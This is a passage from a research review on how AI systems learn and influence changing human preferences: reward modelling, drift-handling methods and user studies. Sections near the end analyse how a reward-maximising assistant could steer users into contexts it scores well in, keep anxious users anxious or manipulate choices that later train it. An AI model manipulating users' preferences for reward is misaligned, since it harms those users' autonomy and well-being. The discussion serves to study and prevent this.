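- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far and how fast the system may shift a person's preferences.
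- *Epistemic integrity* forbids the system from adding to the factual errors on which preferences rest.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* tells the system to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

To measure influence, Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t under π], E[θ_t under π₀])

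The function d measures the distance Δ(t) between a person's preferences at step t and the baseline. Δ(t) must stay below a set maximum at every step, and its sum over all steps must stay within a budget B. This sum counts a lasting change again at every step. If a tutor moves a pupil's taste 2 points from the baseline and it stays there, a budget of 20 runs out after ten steps. The formula also treats a 2-point change in love for Schubert the same as a 2-point change in craving, provided d measures them alike.

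Judgments of legitimacy therefore depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human tutor instead of with no tutor. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. The constraints can also conflict. Correcting a false belief Jayamma holds about what other employers offer would serve epistemic integrity, but it might set her goals against her view of herself and so reduce her inner coherence.

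Someone has to choose the baseline, the distance measure and the limits. Kanwal and Tran describe these choices as partly normative and leave them open, and in their model "designers and institutions" determine the structure of the interaction. One objection is that Constructive Alignment gives developers authority over their users' values. For example, a company that earns money from a teenager's attention could end up deciding how far its chatbot may change the teenager's idea of friendship.

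Kanwal and Tran answer that systems which structure interaction are never neutral, so it is better to make the choices explicit and open to scrutiny. This is a good reason to publish the limits, but publication does little for users who can't challenge them. Letting people set their own limits would reduce the developer's authority, though many would probably keep the default, which the developer would still have to choose. Kanwal and Tran want the requirements to grow with a system's influence, which makes the proposal easier to accept for systems with little influence.

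### What developers have published

Developers already make some of these choices in the documents that specify how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, states that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of people's preferences. Under the Spec, models should also strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

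*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the Spec about what people would endorse on reflection. Under these passages, the model should consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. If someone is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can point out that they may regret sending it. But it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

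This principle is a sensible guard against paternalism because it stops the model from overruling users based on what wiser versions of them would want. It is less useful against the assistant's influence on what users want. If an assistant's earlier replies had led Alice to stop caring about her health, ordering the burger would still be her decision. The principle also does not resolve her original dilemma, since her instruction to refuse fast food was an actual decision, not a prediction.

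Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules, but accepts that clear rules make more sense when mistakes would do serious harm or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. Judgment is attractive here because each of the five tests fails or needs a further value judgment in at least one of the three cases. But Anthropic acknowledges that judgment is harder for other people to predict and evaluate. If an assistant relies on it, users may be unable to tell which of their changes of mind the assistant will respect.

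## Recording the context and the reasons behind a choice

Judging whether a preference change is legitimate often requires facts that a list of choices leaves out, such as whether the person was tired or what persuaded them. These facts would also help a developer predict what the person will choose in a new situation. A developer can collect them by recording the circumstances of each choice or asking people why they made it.

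### Context as an input to the reward model

A standard reward model gives response a to prompt x the score r(x, a). A *context-conditioned* reward model also takes the context c, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B in context c) = σ(r(x, A, c) − r(x, B, c))

Suppose someone picks short answers 90% of the time at work and 10% of the time at leisure, and 70% of their questions come from work. Short answers then make up 66% of their choices overall, so a model fitted without the context c has a reward gap of about 0.66 in favour of short answers in both settings. If c is included, the model can fit a gap of 2.2 at work and −2.2 at leisure.

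The context is usually text, so the developer can add it to the prompt, but this does not ensure that the reward model uses it. If the same response usually wins whatever the context, a model can predict most choices while ignoring it. The developer therefore needs comparisons that keep the original prompt and both responses the same but change the context so that a different response is better.

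Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built a dataset of this kind. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A pupil in a nutrition class should prefer the draft about vitamins and history, while a pupil entering a business competition should prefer the one about sales and supply chains. GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than 20,000 such samples, in pairs with opposite preferences. The context was either a one-sentence criterion or a longer scenario. The table shows how often various judges picked the intended response:

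| Judge | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Same model after training on the new data | 51% | 99% | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| People (100 samples each) | not tested | 97% | 95% |

Training helped a great deal, but the test samples came from the same source as the training samples, and Pitis and colleagues had designed them to be easy to judge once the context was known. The result was more modest on 1,000 real comparisons by users of the website Chatbot Arena. The trained model's accuracy was 77.2% without context and 78.1% with a context that GPT-4 had guessed from the prompt and responses. Accuracy rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 wrote the context after seeing which response the user preferred, but a context written this way can reveal the answer.

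Some models ignored even direct instructions. When the context said to rate poor responses higher, the 8B version of Llama 3 Instruct still chose the usually preferred response 86.5% of the time on one dataset, compared with 29% for the trained model.

Pitis and colleagues also proved a limit on the total error. Let Δ(c) be the true difference in value between two responses in the actual context, Δ̂ the model's estimate, and ĉ the context the model assumes. Then

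|Δ(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ(c) − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first term on the right is the error in judging preferences when the context is known, and the second is the error from using the wrong context. Suppose the user is at leisure and the true gap is −2.2. The model would estimate −2.0 for leisure, but it uses the work context and estimates 2.1. The total error is 4.3, of which 4.1 comes from using the wrong context.

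### Inferring what a person wants from past choices

Users seldom describe their circumstances in full, so a system may have to infer them. Pitis and colleagues tried this with five invented user profiles. Their model predicted 53% of a user's choices with no profile, 64% with a profile that GPT-4 Turbo had inferred from two earlier choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the true profile. GPT-4 Turbo also simulated the users' choices, so real people's choices may be harder to predict.

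A simpler method is to put a user's past comparisons in the prompt and let the reward model infer what they have in common. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models trained this way really learn from those comparisons. The researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on the past comparisons, so that they described a user with the opposite tastes. The models still kept about 86% of the predictions they had originally got right. Including the comparisons did have an effect, in one case raising accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but the models had probably learned to rely on other clues, such as which questions a user had asked before.

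Wang and colleagues instead write each past comparison into a small set of weights specific to the user:

W_new = W_old + η · v · (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, v is a direction associated with higher reward, and η is the step size. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the update. With this method, swapping the labels changed 78% of the initially correct predictions. For the smaller of two models, accuracy on new comparisons rose from 53% to 75% on one dataset, from 60% to 64% on another and from 51% to 61% on a third. The users were simulated, and both models were very small by current standards, with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters.

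Choices may also carry too little information for this kind of inference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that a reward model can't adapt to an unfamiliar person from choices in the prompt alone, but can if it is also given the time each choice took. This makes sense, because a quick choice suggests a strong preference, and participants in the kidney studies slowed down on close decisions. The method in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) steers a reward model with example choices but assumes they all reflect the same criterion, so if a user's examples come from both work and leisure, someone has to sort them first.

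Adding background information can make predictions worse. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, report that standard reward models became less accurate when given a user's raw history, because they had not been trained for such input. In the main test, where models did not see the user's history, the best model reached 75.94% accuracy in its strongest subject area. That score therefore measures how well general ideas of a good answer predict one person's preferences, not how well a model uses information about that person.

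### Knowing when a preference applies

An assistant that has learned a preference must still recognise when that preference applies. In *CUPID* (2025), ten language models tried to infer users' context-dependent preferences from earlier conversations. Less than half of what each model inferred was correct, and each model inferred less than 65% of what it should have.

Newer models still struggle to judge when a preference applies, even when they know the preference. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, a user's preference and the same request in two situations, only one of which called for following the preference. When the models chose from four prepared replies, they handled both situations correctly in 24–66% of the 1,227 pairs. When they wrote their own answers, they did so in only 4–18%, and usually followed the preference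 in both situations.

In one example, a user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee. At a market where their credit covers only coffee from a self-serve urn, they ask the assistant what to order. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee from the prepared replies, but in its own answer it advised skipping the urn and getting coffee at another shop later. The AI judge counted that answer as a failure, though someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might well agree with it. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one option for each situation, which can be a sensible response to uncertainty. So the low scores may overstate the problem. However, two people who checked 200 pairs from a revised version almost always agreed on when the preference applied.

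*BenchPreS* (2026) found a similar pattern in tests of formal communication. Models that more often applied preferences where they were appropriate also more often applied them where they weren't. The models seemed to differ in how strongly they followed preferences in general, not in how well they distinguished between the two cases.

### Asking before answering

An assistant that is unsure of the context can ask. One question about whether the user is at work could settle how long an answer should be, but asking it every time would be tiresome. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, express this trade-off as a quantity to minimise:

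α · (the user's effort) + β · (disagreement between the system and the user)

The weights α and β set how much each cost matters. Even one question may be too many for a choice of font, where α should be much larger than β, but several may be worthwhile for a medical decision.

In their experiments, GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, it asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented borderline cases for people to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for the articles, labelled existing examples. Each of the 388 participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from what they had told it.

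The interviews predicted people's answers better than the written paragraphs did in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs on all three topics, although the difference on stealing bread could be due to chance. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing.

An interview of this kind is still one-shot elicitation, but it can cover situations the person would not have thought to mention. One participant said they would approve of stealing bread to feed their family but not to get back at the company that made it, and a list of choices might contain neither case.

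### What kidney choices leave out

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. Participants said which patient characteristics mattered, then chose between patients in three pairs and explained their choices. AI models of such choices often give each characteristic a fixed weight and add up the results, which implies that a second child counts as much as the first. One participant said that having children mattered but having two rather than one did not. Two others counted children only if the children or the patient were young. Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent.

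A more flexible model could learn such rules from enough choices, but it would have more trouble learning the reasons behind them. Participants who prioritized patients with longer waits did so because these patients needed a kidney more urgently, had suffered longer on dialysis, or deserved their turn. These reasons may lead to the same choice between two patients on dialysis. But if one patient had waited for years without needing dialysis, a participant concerned about suffering would have no reason to count the wait, while one concerned about turns would.

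Being asked for reasons also changed some people's minds. Four of the 20 participants revised their view of what mattered, including two who changed their position on children when the interviewer asked them to explain it. Another first said working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. A survey would have recorded only the final choice.

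In interviews, many participants said that giving each characteristic a weight came closest to how they decided, but they could only say which characteristics mattered more, not by how much. Researchers can estimate those weights from participants' choices, so the two methods work better together.

### The moral graph

A developer who collects reasons from many people has to combine them. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose a *moral graph*, which records which values people consider wiser in which contexts. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open, which is a practical matter, and that it suits an intimate conversation, which reflects a value.

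In the study, a representative sample of 500 Americans each chose one of three requests that a chatbot might receive, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. GPT-4 then interviewed them about what the chatbot should consider. If someone offered a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made themselves. It then summarised their value on a card for them to edit and approve.

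Participants next read stories, also written by GPT-4, about people who had moved from one value to another, and said whether these people had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers added an arrow to the graph from the first value to the second for that context. They then ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, which gives a value more credit if the values it was judged wiser than also rank highly.

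The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. The median participant took 15 minutes. People on both sides of the abortion debate often agreed about which values were wiser, perhaps because the interviews had moved them from slogans to more personal concerns.

The stories are the weakest part of this evidence. Klingefjord and colleagues told GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Showing other participants a story about the reverse change would test this. If those participants also approved of the reverse change, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's writing more than wisdom.

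It is also unclear how much the contexts matter. Participants endorsed 38.2% of the values from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the other scenarios. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalise, but the cards could also be too general to specify how a chatbot's advice about abortion should differ from its advice about homework. The researchers did not train a model on the graph, so they could not show whether the contexts would matter in practice.

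### Too many contexts to list

Ten yes-or-no facts about a situation produce 1,024 possible contexts, and 20 produce more than a million. Nobody could collect comparisons for each one. A reward model that takes a description of the context as input can generalise to new combinations, but someone still has to decide which facts to record.

A more detailed context makes preferences easier to predict but is harder to infer. In the extreme case that Pitis and colleagues describe, the context states which response is better, so judging the responses is trivial, but finding the context is as hard as writing the best answer. They suspect that useful contexts have an intermediate level of detail, and that one description can settle many choices. The invented user profiles give some support to this idea.

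Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would avoid the list by aligning a general-purpose assistant with standards for what a good assistant does. A good human assistant can work without a separate rule for every situation, but has to notice what is unusual about each one. Current models often fail to do this.

Recording more context also reduces users' privacy. Li and colleagues warn that a few facts about a person can be enough to predict many others. A user might be glad to have an assistant record that they are busy but not want it to infer that they are ill.

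### Reasons made up after the choice

People's explanations don't always match their choices. In the email experiment, one participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. In the larger kidney study, people's ratings of what had influenced them also differed from the weights fitted to their choices. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews can't reveal considerations that participants used but didn't mention.

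A developer can test whether people's reasons predict choices they have not yet made, as Li and colleagues did. An explanation someone invented on the spot can pass this test if they go on to follow it. The test is therefore enough for a developer who only wants accurate predictions, but not for one who wants to know whether the preference existed before the interview, since people may construct preferences while explaining them.

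Li and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing the judgments of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had only written a paragraph. The share answering "yes" to each question was similar in both groups. This is some evidence against a general push in one direction, but the groups were small, and changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

### Steering people towards an easy context

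A context-conditioned reward model creates a new risk if the AI system can affect the context. Suppose someone with an illness sometimes wants reassurance and sometimes wants facts. A reward model might score the better and worse responses 3 and 1 when the person wants reassurance, and 2 and 0 when they want facts. Scores of 12 and 10 in the second context would fit the data just as well, because each comparison is between two responses in the same context and reveals only the difference between their scores. The data therefore cannot show which context is better for the person.

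However, this arbitrary difference matters if the developer trains a system to maximise total reward over a conversation. The system gains a point per reply by keeping the person in need of reassurance under the first set of scores, or by making them want facts under the second. Putting the scores on a meaningful common scale would not remove the problem, because the system may be better at comforting people than at explaining their illness, and so get more reward from a user who wants comfort. The same incentive leads a system maximising real-time reward to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

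A developer can weaken the incentive by comparing responses only within the context that held before the system replied, and giving no credit for the context that follows. The system is then not penalized when an anxious person stays anxious, but it also gets no credit for helping them. The developer should also prevent the system from choosing the context used to score it, because it could otherwise learn to treat whatever it does best as what users want.

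Letting users state the context themselves is safer, but the assistant can still influence what they say. "Would you like the quick version?" and "Would you like the full explanation?" offer the same choice, and people may tend to say yes to either one. A developer could vary the wording at random and check whether users' answers depend on it.

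## Updating a preference model as preferences change

A person's preferences can change even when the context stays the same, so a developer needs to record the date of each judgment as well as its context, and needs a rule for how much weight to give older judgments. Researchers have proposed several such rules, based on different assumptions about why people's answers change.

### A reward that depends on time

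The time-dependent Bradley–Terry model adds a time step t to the ordinary formula:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(r(x, A, t) − r(x, B, t))

If the reward could change without limit, last month's judgments would reveal nothing about this month's preferences. Son and colleagues therefore assume that the total change over the whole period stays below a known amount B, though it may come gradually or all at once. Their method, *non-stationary DPO* (NS-DPO), estimates the reward only at the present time T. It uses all the earlier judgments but multiplies the penalty for each one by a weight that falls with age:

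loss = −Σ γ^(T−t−1) · ln σ(r(x, chosen, T) − r(x, rejected, T))

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A judgment from the latest step, T − 1, has a weight of 1, and one from ten steps earlier has a weight of γ^10.

As in ordinary DPO, replacing each reward with the language model's implicit reward cancels the term in Z(x) and leaves

loss = −Σ γ^(T−t−1) · ln σ(τ ln[π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)] − τ ln[π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)])

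With γ = 1, this is ordinary DPO. The time-dependent model does not itself imply that weights should fall this way. Son and colleagues took the discount from earlier research on decision problems with changing rewards, then proved that it limits the error.

### Speed and noise

Suppose someone makes 100 evenly spaced judgments between short and long answers. They choose the short answer in 70% of the first 90 and 30% of the last ten. The table shows what a model fitted to these judgments would learn on average.

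| γ | Weight on the last ten | Effective sample | Fitted rate of choosing short | New judgments needed to favour long | Margin of error if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 66% | 91 | ±9 points |
| 0.95 | 40% | 39 | 54% | 14 | ±14 points |
| 0.9 | 65% | 19 | 44% | 7 | ±21 points |

The effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each judgment. It is the number of equally weighted judgments that would give an equally precise estimate.

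After ten judgments, only the model with γ = 0.9 reflects the reversal. But if the person had kept choosing short answers 70% of the time, the same model could easily have estimated the rate at anywhere from 49% to 91%. Lowering γ makes the model respond faster to chance runs of choices as well as to real changes in preference.

In their proof, Son and colleagues set γ = 1 − √(B / dT), where B is the most that preferences could have changed and d is the number of parameters in the model. A larger B therefore means a heavier discount. Their limit on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of judgments, rather than the square root that is standard for fixed preferences, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. To use the formula, the developer also has to know B before looking for the change.

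### Experiments with simulated drift

In the simplest test, Son and colleagues used a known rule to generate 20 judgments at each of 100 time steps. The rule stayed fixed for the first third of the period, changed gradually during the second, and stayed fixed again for the last. The formula above gives a γ of about 0.94 for this case, but the exact value made little difference. NS-DPO ranked more than 80% of new pairs correctly with any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, while ordinary DPO did much worse.

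They then trained Llama 2 7B on three kinds of altered dataset:

- In survey questions on global issues, the labels moved gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO's accuracy on the final opinions was above 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO.
- In a set of general chatbot responses, the labels switched from one reward model to another after 50, 65 or 80 of the 100 steps. The later the switch and the more labels it reversed, the further ordinary DPO fell behind.
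- In a set of risky requests, the labels moved from a score for helpfulness to a score for safety. When this happened gradually, NS-DPO was more than 10 percentage points more accurate.

NS-DPO's advantage reached about 20 points in the most extreme cases and disappeared when the switch reversed 70% of the labels or fewer. NS-DPO also matched ordinary DPO when preferences did not change. In the survey test, adding the time step to the prompt made no meaningful difference, although in principle it would let a model learn the trend.

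The researchers simulated drift in all of these experiments by switching the source of the labels, rather than observing people change their minds, so they knew that the later labels were the right target. For the sudden switches in the third dataset, they calculated γ from the time of the switch. For a switch at step 80, their formula gives a γ of 0.77, which leaves the older labels almost no weight. The experiments show that discounting older labels works when newer ones are better by construction, but they don't measure how often people's newer labels are better.

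### Windows, restarts and noise-robust training

A *sliding window* gives the latest judgments full weight and ignores the rest. With the 100 judgments above, a window of ten would contain only judgments that reflect the new preference, but the estimate would have a margin of error of 28 points. A window of 20 would contain equal numbers of old and new judgments. In Son and colleagues' simulation, a window of 33 steps worked best because the final preference had lasted about that long. Longer windows included conflicting judgments, and learning was slower with a window of ten.

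*Restarting* means periodically discarding everything and beginning again. It suits preferences that change suddenly and then remain stable, as long as the restart is well timed. A restart after judgment 50 would leave 40 old judgments and ten new ones, while a restart after judgment 100 would leave none.

*Noise-robust DPO*, which Chowdhury and colleagues developed in 2024, rests on the opposite assumption, that the preference is fixed and some labels are wrong. If a known share ε of labels is flipped at random, and people appear to choose the short answer at a rate q, the true rate is

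p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

In the example, q is 66%. A developer who assumes that 10% of labels are flipped gets (0.66 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 70%, which is exactly the old preference. The correction removes all trace of the reversal because ten judgments from someone who has changed their mind have the same effect on the total as ten mistakes scattered through the data. The judgments' dates could show the difference, but this method doesn't use them.

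### Forgetting only part of what a system has learned

Discounts, windows and restarts all discard information about tastes that have not changed. Someone who starts to prefer detailed answers probably still wants accurate ones. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a system that discards information selectively. The system predicts how the user will rate responses from several language models, chooses among them, and tracks its uncertainty about each feature of the responses. When a prediction is unusually wrong, the system increases its uncertainty only about that response's features, so it tries more alternatives there.

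The system judges what is unusual from a running average of each user's prediction errors:

new average = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error

Suppose the average prediction error is 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the user rates a response 0.3 when the system predicted 0.8. The average jumps to 0.38 and the system starts to explore. The drawback of reacting this quickly is that a careless click has the same effect as a change of taste. If the next prediction is off by only 0.10, the average falls back to 0.18.

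Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on ratings from PRISM, with 1,500 users and 21 language models. With moderate drift, selective forgetting earned ratings 4 points higher on a 100-point scale than always picking the response with the highest predicted rating. It beat the window and discount methods by 3 to 10 points. A model that stopped learning before the drift scored 48.0, below the 53.7 for random choice. The original ratings came from real people, but the researchers again simulated the drift.

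### Retraining on dated human judgments

Nie and colleagues provide a better test of periodic retraining by reporting how Meta's reward models performed on four dated batches of human comparisons from 2024. Each model learned from all the batches up to its own date. The table shows how often each model agreed with annotators who had judged finished conversations.

| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
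|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model was little better than chance a month later, probably because the conversations and responses had changed and the older models had not been trained on enough similar examples. If annotators had reversed their preferences, learning the new ones should have made the December model worse at predicting the old ones, but it did slightly better on the September batch than the September model had. If the change was in the conversations and responses, discounting the September data would have thrown away judgments that were still valid.

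The agreement between batches is only weak evidence that users' tastes were stable. The comparisons came from annotators, and Nie and colleagues attribute the agreement to keeping the annotation guidelines consistent. Guidelines that hold annotators to one standard would also hide a change in what users want.

Other recent work with real feedback also does not show whether individuals' preferences change. *DRIFT* (2025) repeatedly trains a model on complaints from real conversations, pairing each response that a user disliked with a new one from the current model. It did better than two other iterative methods on standard tests, but those tests did not measure preference change. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang et al., 2026) assembles 317 million judgments from everyday decisions, such as votes on jokes and acceptances of academic papers. A trend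 in such data could come from a change in who was judging, even if no individual had changed their mind.

Frequent retraining can also be impractical for individual users. *Drift (2025)*, an unrelated method despite its name, avoids retraining by adding each new judgment to a list that steers the model as it writes.

*Pref-GUIDE (2025)* addresses how people's standards change while they score an AI agent in real time. A trainer might score two early attempts 60 and 70, then two later attempts 30 and 40 because they have come to expect more. The method compares scores only within windows of about five seconds, so it learns that the second attempt in each pair was better and ignores the fall from 70 to 30. This works if the trainer has become stricter but still likes the same things. However, it would also ignore a real decline in quality between the two windows.

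### People who are still discovering what they like

All these methods treat a person's choice as noisy evidence of what they prefer at the time. But someone who is trying things out may choose an option because they don't yet know whether they like it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) models an assistant for such a person. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards. In the assistive version, the person asks for an option, but the assistant makes the final choice, and only the person experiences the reward.

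Suppose the options are kinds of podcast, and the person follows a simple habit of asking for the same kind again after enjoying an episode and for a random other kind after disliking one. On Monday the assistant played history and the person enjoyed it. Tuesday's round has three steps:

1. The person asks for history.
2. The assistant infers that Monday's episode went well, since the person would otherwise have asked for something else. It could play history again, but it decides to try comedy, which the person has never heard.
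3. The person listens to the comedy episode and finds out whether they like it. Their request on Wednesday will reveal the answer to the assistant.

The habit is a poor way to choose podcasts alone, because one bad episode drives the person away from their favourite kind. But the assistant can learn everything it needs from choices made this way. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, Chan and colleagues measured the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. People who followed this habit with help lost 3.5 points, close to the 3.2 points lost by people who used the best strategy without help.

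The loss doubled when the assistant wrongly assumed that the person already knew their tastes. For four of the five learning strategies tested, help based on this assumption was worse than no help. An assistant that always chooses whatever the person has requested most often can also keep them stuck with a mediocre option they settled on too early. Giving older choices less weight would not fix this, because the recent choices are all for the same option.

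In this model, the person is learning what their fixed tastes are. This makes it a version of the discovered preference hypothesis, with the same weakness if people construct their tastes as they go. The researchers also chose the strategies that the simulated people followed, and an assistant trained for one strategy often did harm when paired with a person using another.

### Updating an objective that leaves things out

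An objective may need revision even if the person's tastes and their knowledge of them stay fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider an AI system whose objective mentions only some of the things a person cares about. In their example, the designer of a recommender cares equally about advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the community's well-being (D):

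utility = A + B + C + D, where A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Users' finite attention limits how high A, B, C and D can be together. Revenue (A) and engagement (B) are easier to measure, so the designer tells the system to maximise only A + B. Suppose A and B start at 1, C and D start at 7, and none can fall below zero. Utility, the sum of all four, starts at 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four are at 5. The system then continues until A and B are about 7.1 and C and D are zero, which leaves utility at 14.1, lower than at the start.

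Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under fairly general conditions, any fixed objective that omits something eventually makes the person worse off. If the omitted things can get bad enough, the harm has no limit. They propose repeatedly updating the objective to cover whatever matters most at the moment. At the start, a little more revenue is worth much more than a little more diversity, so A + B is a good objective. Once all four reach 5, the designer should stop or change course.

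Each update provably brings an improvement if the system wastes nothing, moves slowly compared with the updates, and never obstructs them. The designer must also know which attributes matter most at every update, including those that were initially too hard to measure. Updates may have to come quickly, because a small error can do a lot of damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends (2025)* proves that an objective that gives even slight credit to a means, such as earning money, can lead a system to pursue the means forever and never reach the goal.

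### When the newest answers are worse

Keswani and colleagues match the updating method to the cause of the preference change. Reweighting suits legitimate changes, noise-robust training suits random ones, and assistive methods suit people who are still learning what they want. But developers seldom know the cause, and each method can fail when the newest answers result from tiredness or manipulation.

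| Method | Assumed reason that answers change | If the newest answers reflect fatigue | If they reflect manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Preferences move, so newer answers are closer to the truth | Tired answers get the most weight | The model quickly adopts the induced preference |
| Sliding window | The same, and answers beyond a certain age are useless | Careful answers may drop out entirely | No record of the earlier preference remains in training |
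| Restart | Preferences change suddenly and then settle | A tired spell after a restart sets the new baseline | The same happens with a manipulated spell |
| Selective forgetting | Some tastes change and others don't | The system reopens questions it had settled correctly | It relearns exactly the tastes that someone has manipulated |
| Noise-robust DPO | People slip at random and at a known rate | It works unless tired people all err in the same direction | It resists at first, then accepts the new answers as they accumulate |
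| Retraining on all data | New situations arise, but old answers remain valid | Earlier answers dilute the tired ones | Earlier answers dilute the manipulated ones for a while |
| Assistive bandit | People learn about fixed tastes | A lazy repeat request looks like enjoyment | Persuasion looks like discovery |
| Updated objective | Circumstances change what matters most | The person may overlook what the objective omits | The guarantee of improvement no longer holds |

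In the kidney study, participants may have simplified their decisions because they were tired or because their views had become clearer. If a developer gave each session half the weight of the next, the fifth session would carry 52% of the total weight and the first only 3%, which would be a mistake if participants were tired. Choosing the weighting factor γ that best predicts the next session would not show which explanation is right, because answers people give when tired are good predictors of their later answers if they are still tired.

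Manipulation is more dangerous when the system that learns from the answers also influences them. With γ = 0.9, an assistant that talked a user into seven uncharacteristic choices could reverse the estimated preference in the earlier example, and the developer would then train the next version to serve the reversed preference. Without discounting, the reversal would take 91 choices. Slower updating gives some protection against manipulation, but it doesn't prevent lock-in, where a system keeps reinforcing the preferences it started with.

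Developers could look for such influence by keeping a random group of users on an older version. If only users of the new version change their answers, the new version probably caused the change, and developers can examine how it did so before giving those answers more weight.

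## Following one person's preferences over weeks and months

A developer needs newer judgments before it can give them more weight. It can ask the person again later, or infer their current preferences from their past conversations. Asking takes the person's time, and inference can go wrong without anyone noticing.

### A second rating after a related event

People usually rate a chatbot's answer before they have used it. Someone may give a travel plan top marks and find out at the station that the train it recommends no longer runs. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, describe BITE, a browser extension that asks for a second rating once the person has probably had a chance to act on the answer. It works in three steps:

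1. When someone uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, a language model checks whether the conversation fits one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework. If it does, a pop-up asks the user to rate the answer's accuracy, relevance, trustworthiness and other qualities on five-point scales.
2. BITE then looks for a message in the user's Gmail that is on the same topic and shares many of the same words, such as a booking confirmation.
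3. When it finds one, BITE displays the old conversation and asks whether the user would now rate it differently. It also asks permission to share the browsing history from the time in between, which otherwise stays on the user's computer.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and 71 of these received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Most of the revisions were unfavourable:

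| Quality | Ratings raised | Ratings lowered | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Only the fall in trust was statistically significant. If ratings had no tendency to rise or fall, a shift this large would occur 4.5% of the time. With five independent tests, the chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck is about 23%.

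The p-value for clarity suggests that these figures come from very few people. It is 0.068, which the test, in its usual approximate form, gives when only four people change their ratings and all four lower them. If 29 independent ratings had all fallen, the p-value would have been far below 0.001. The researchers therefore seem to have tested each person's average, which is reasonable but leaves at most eight data points.

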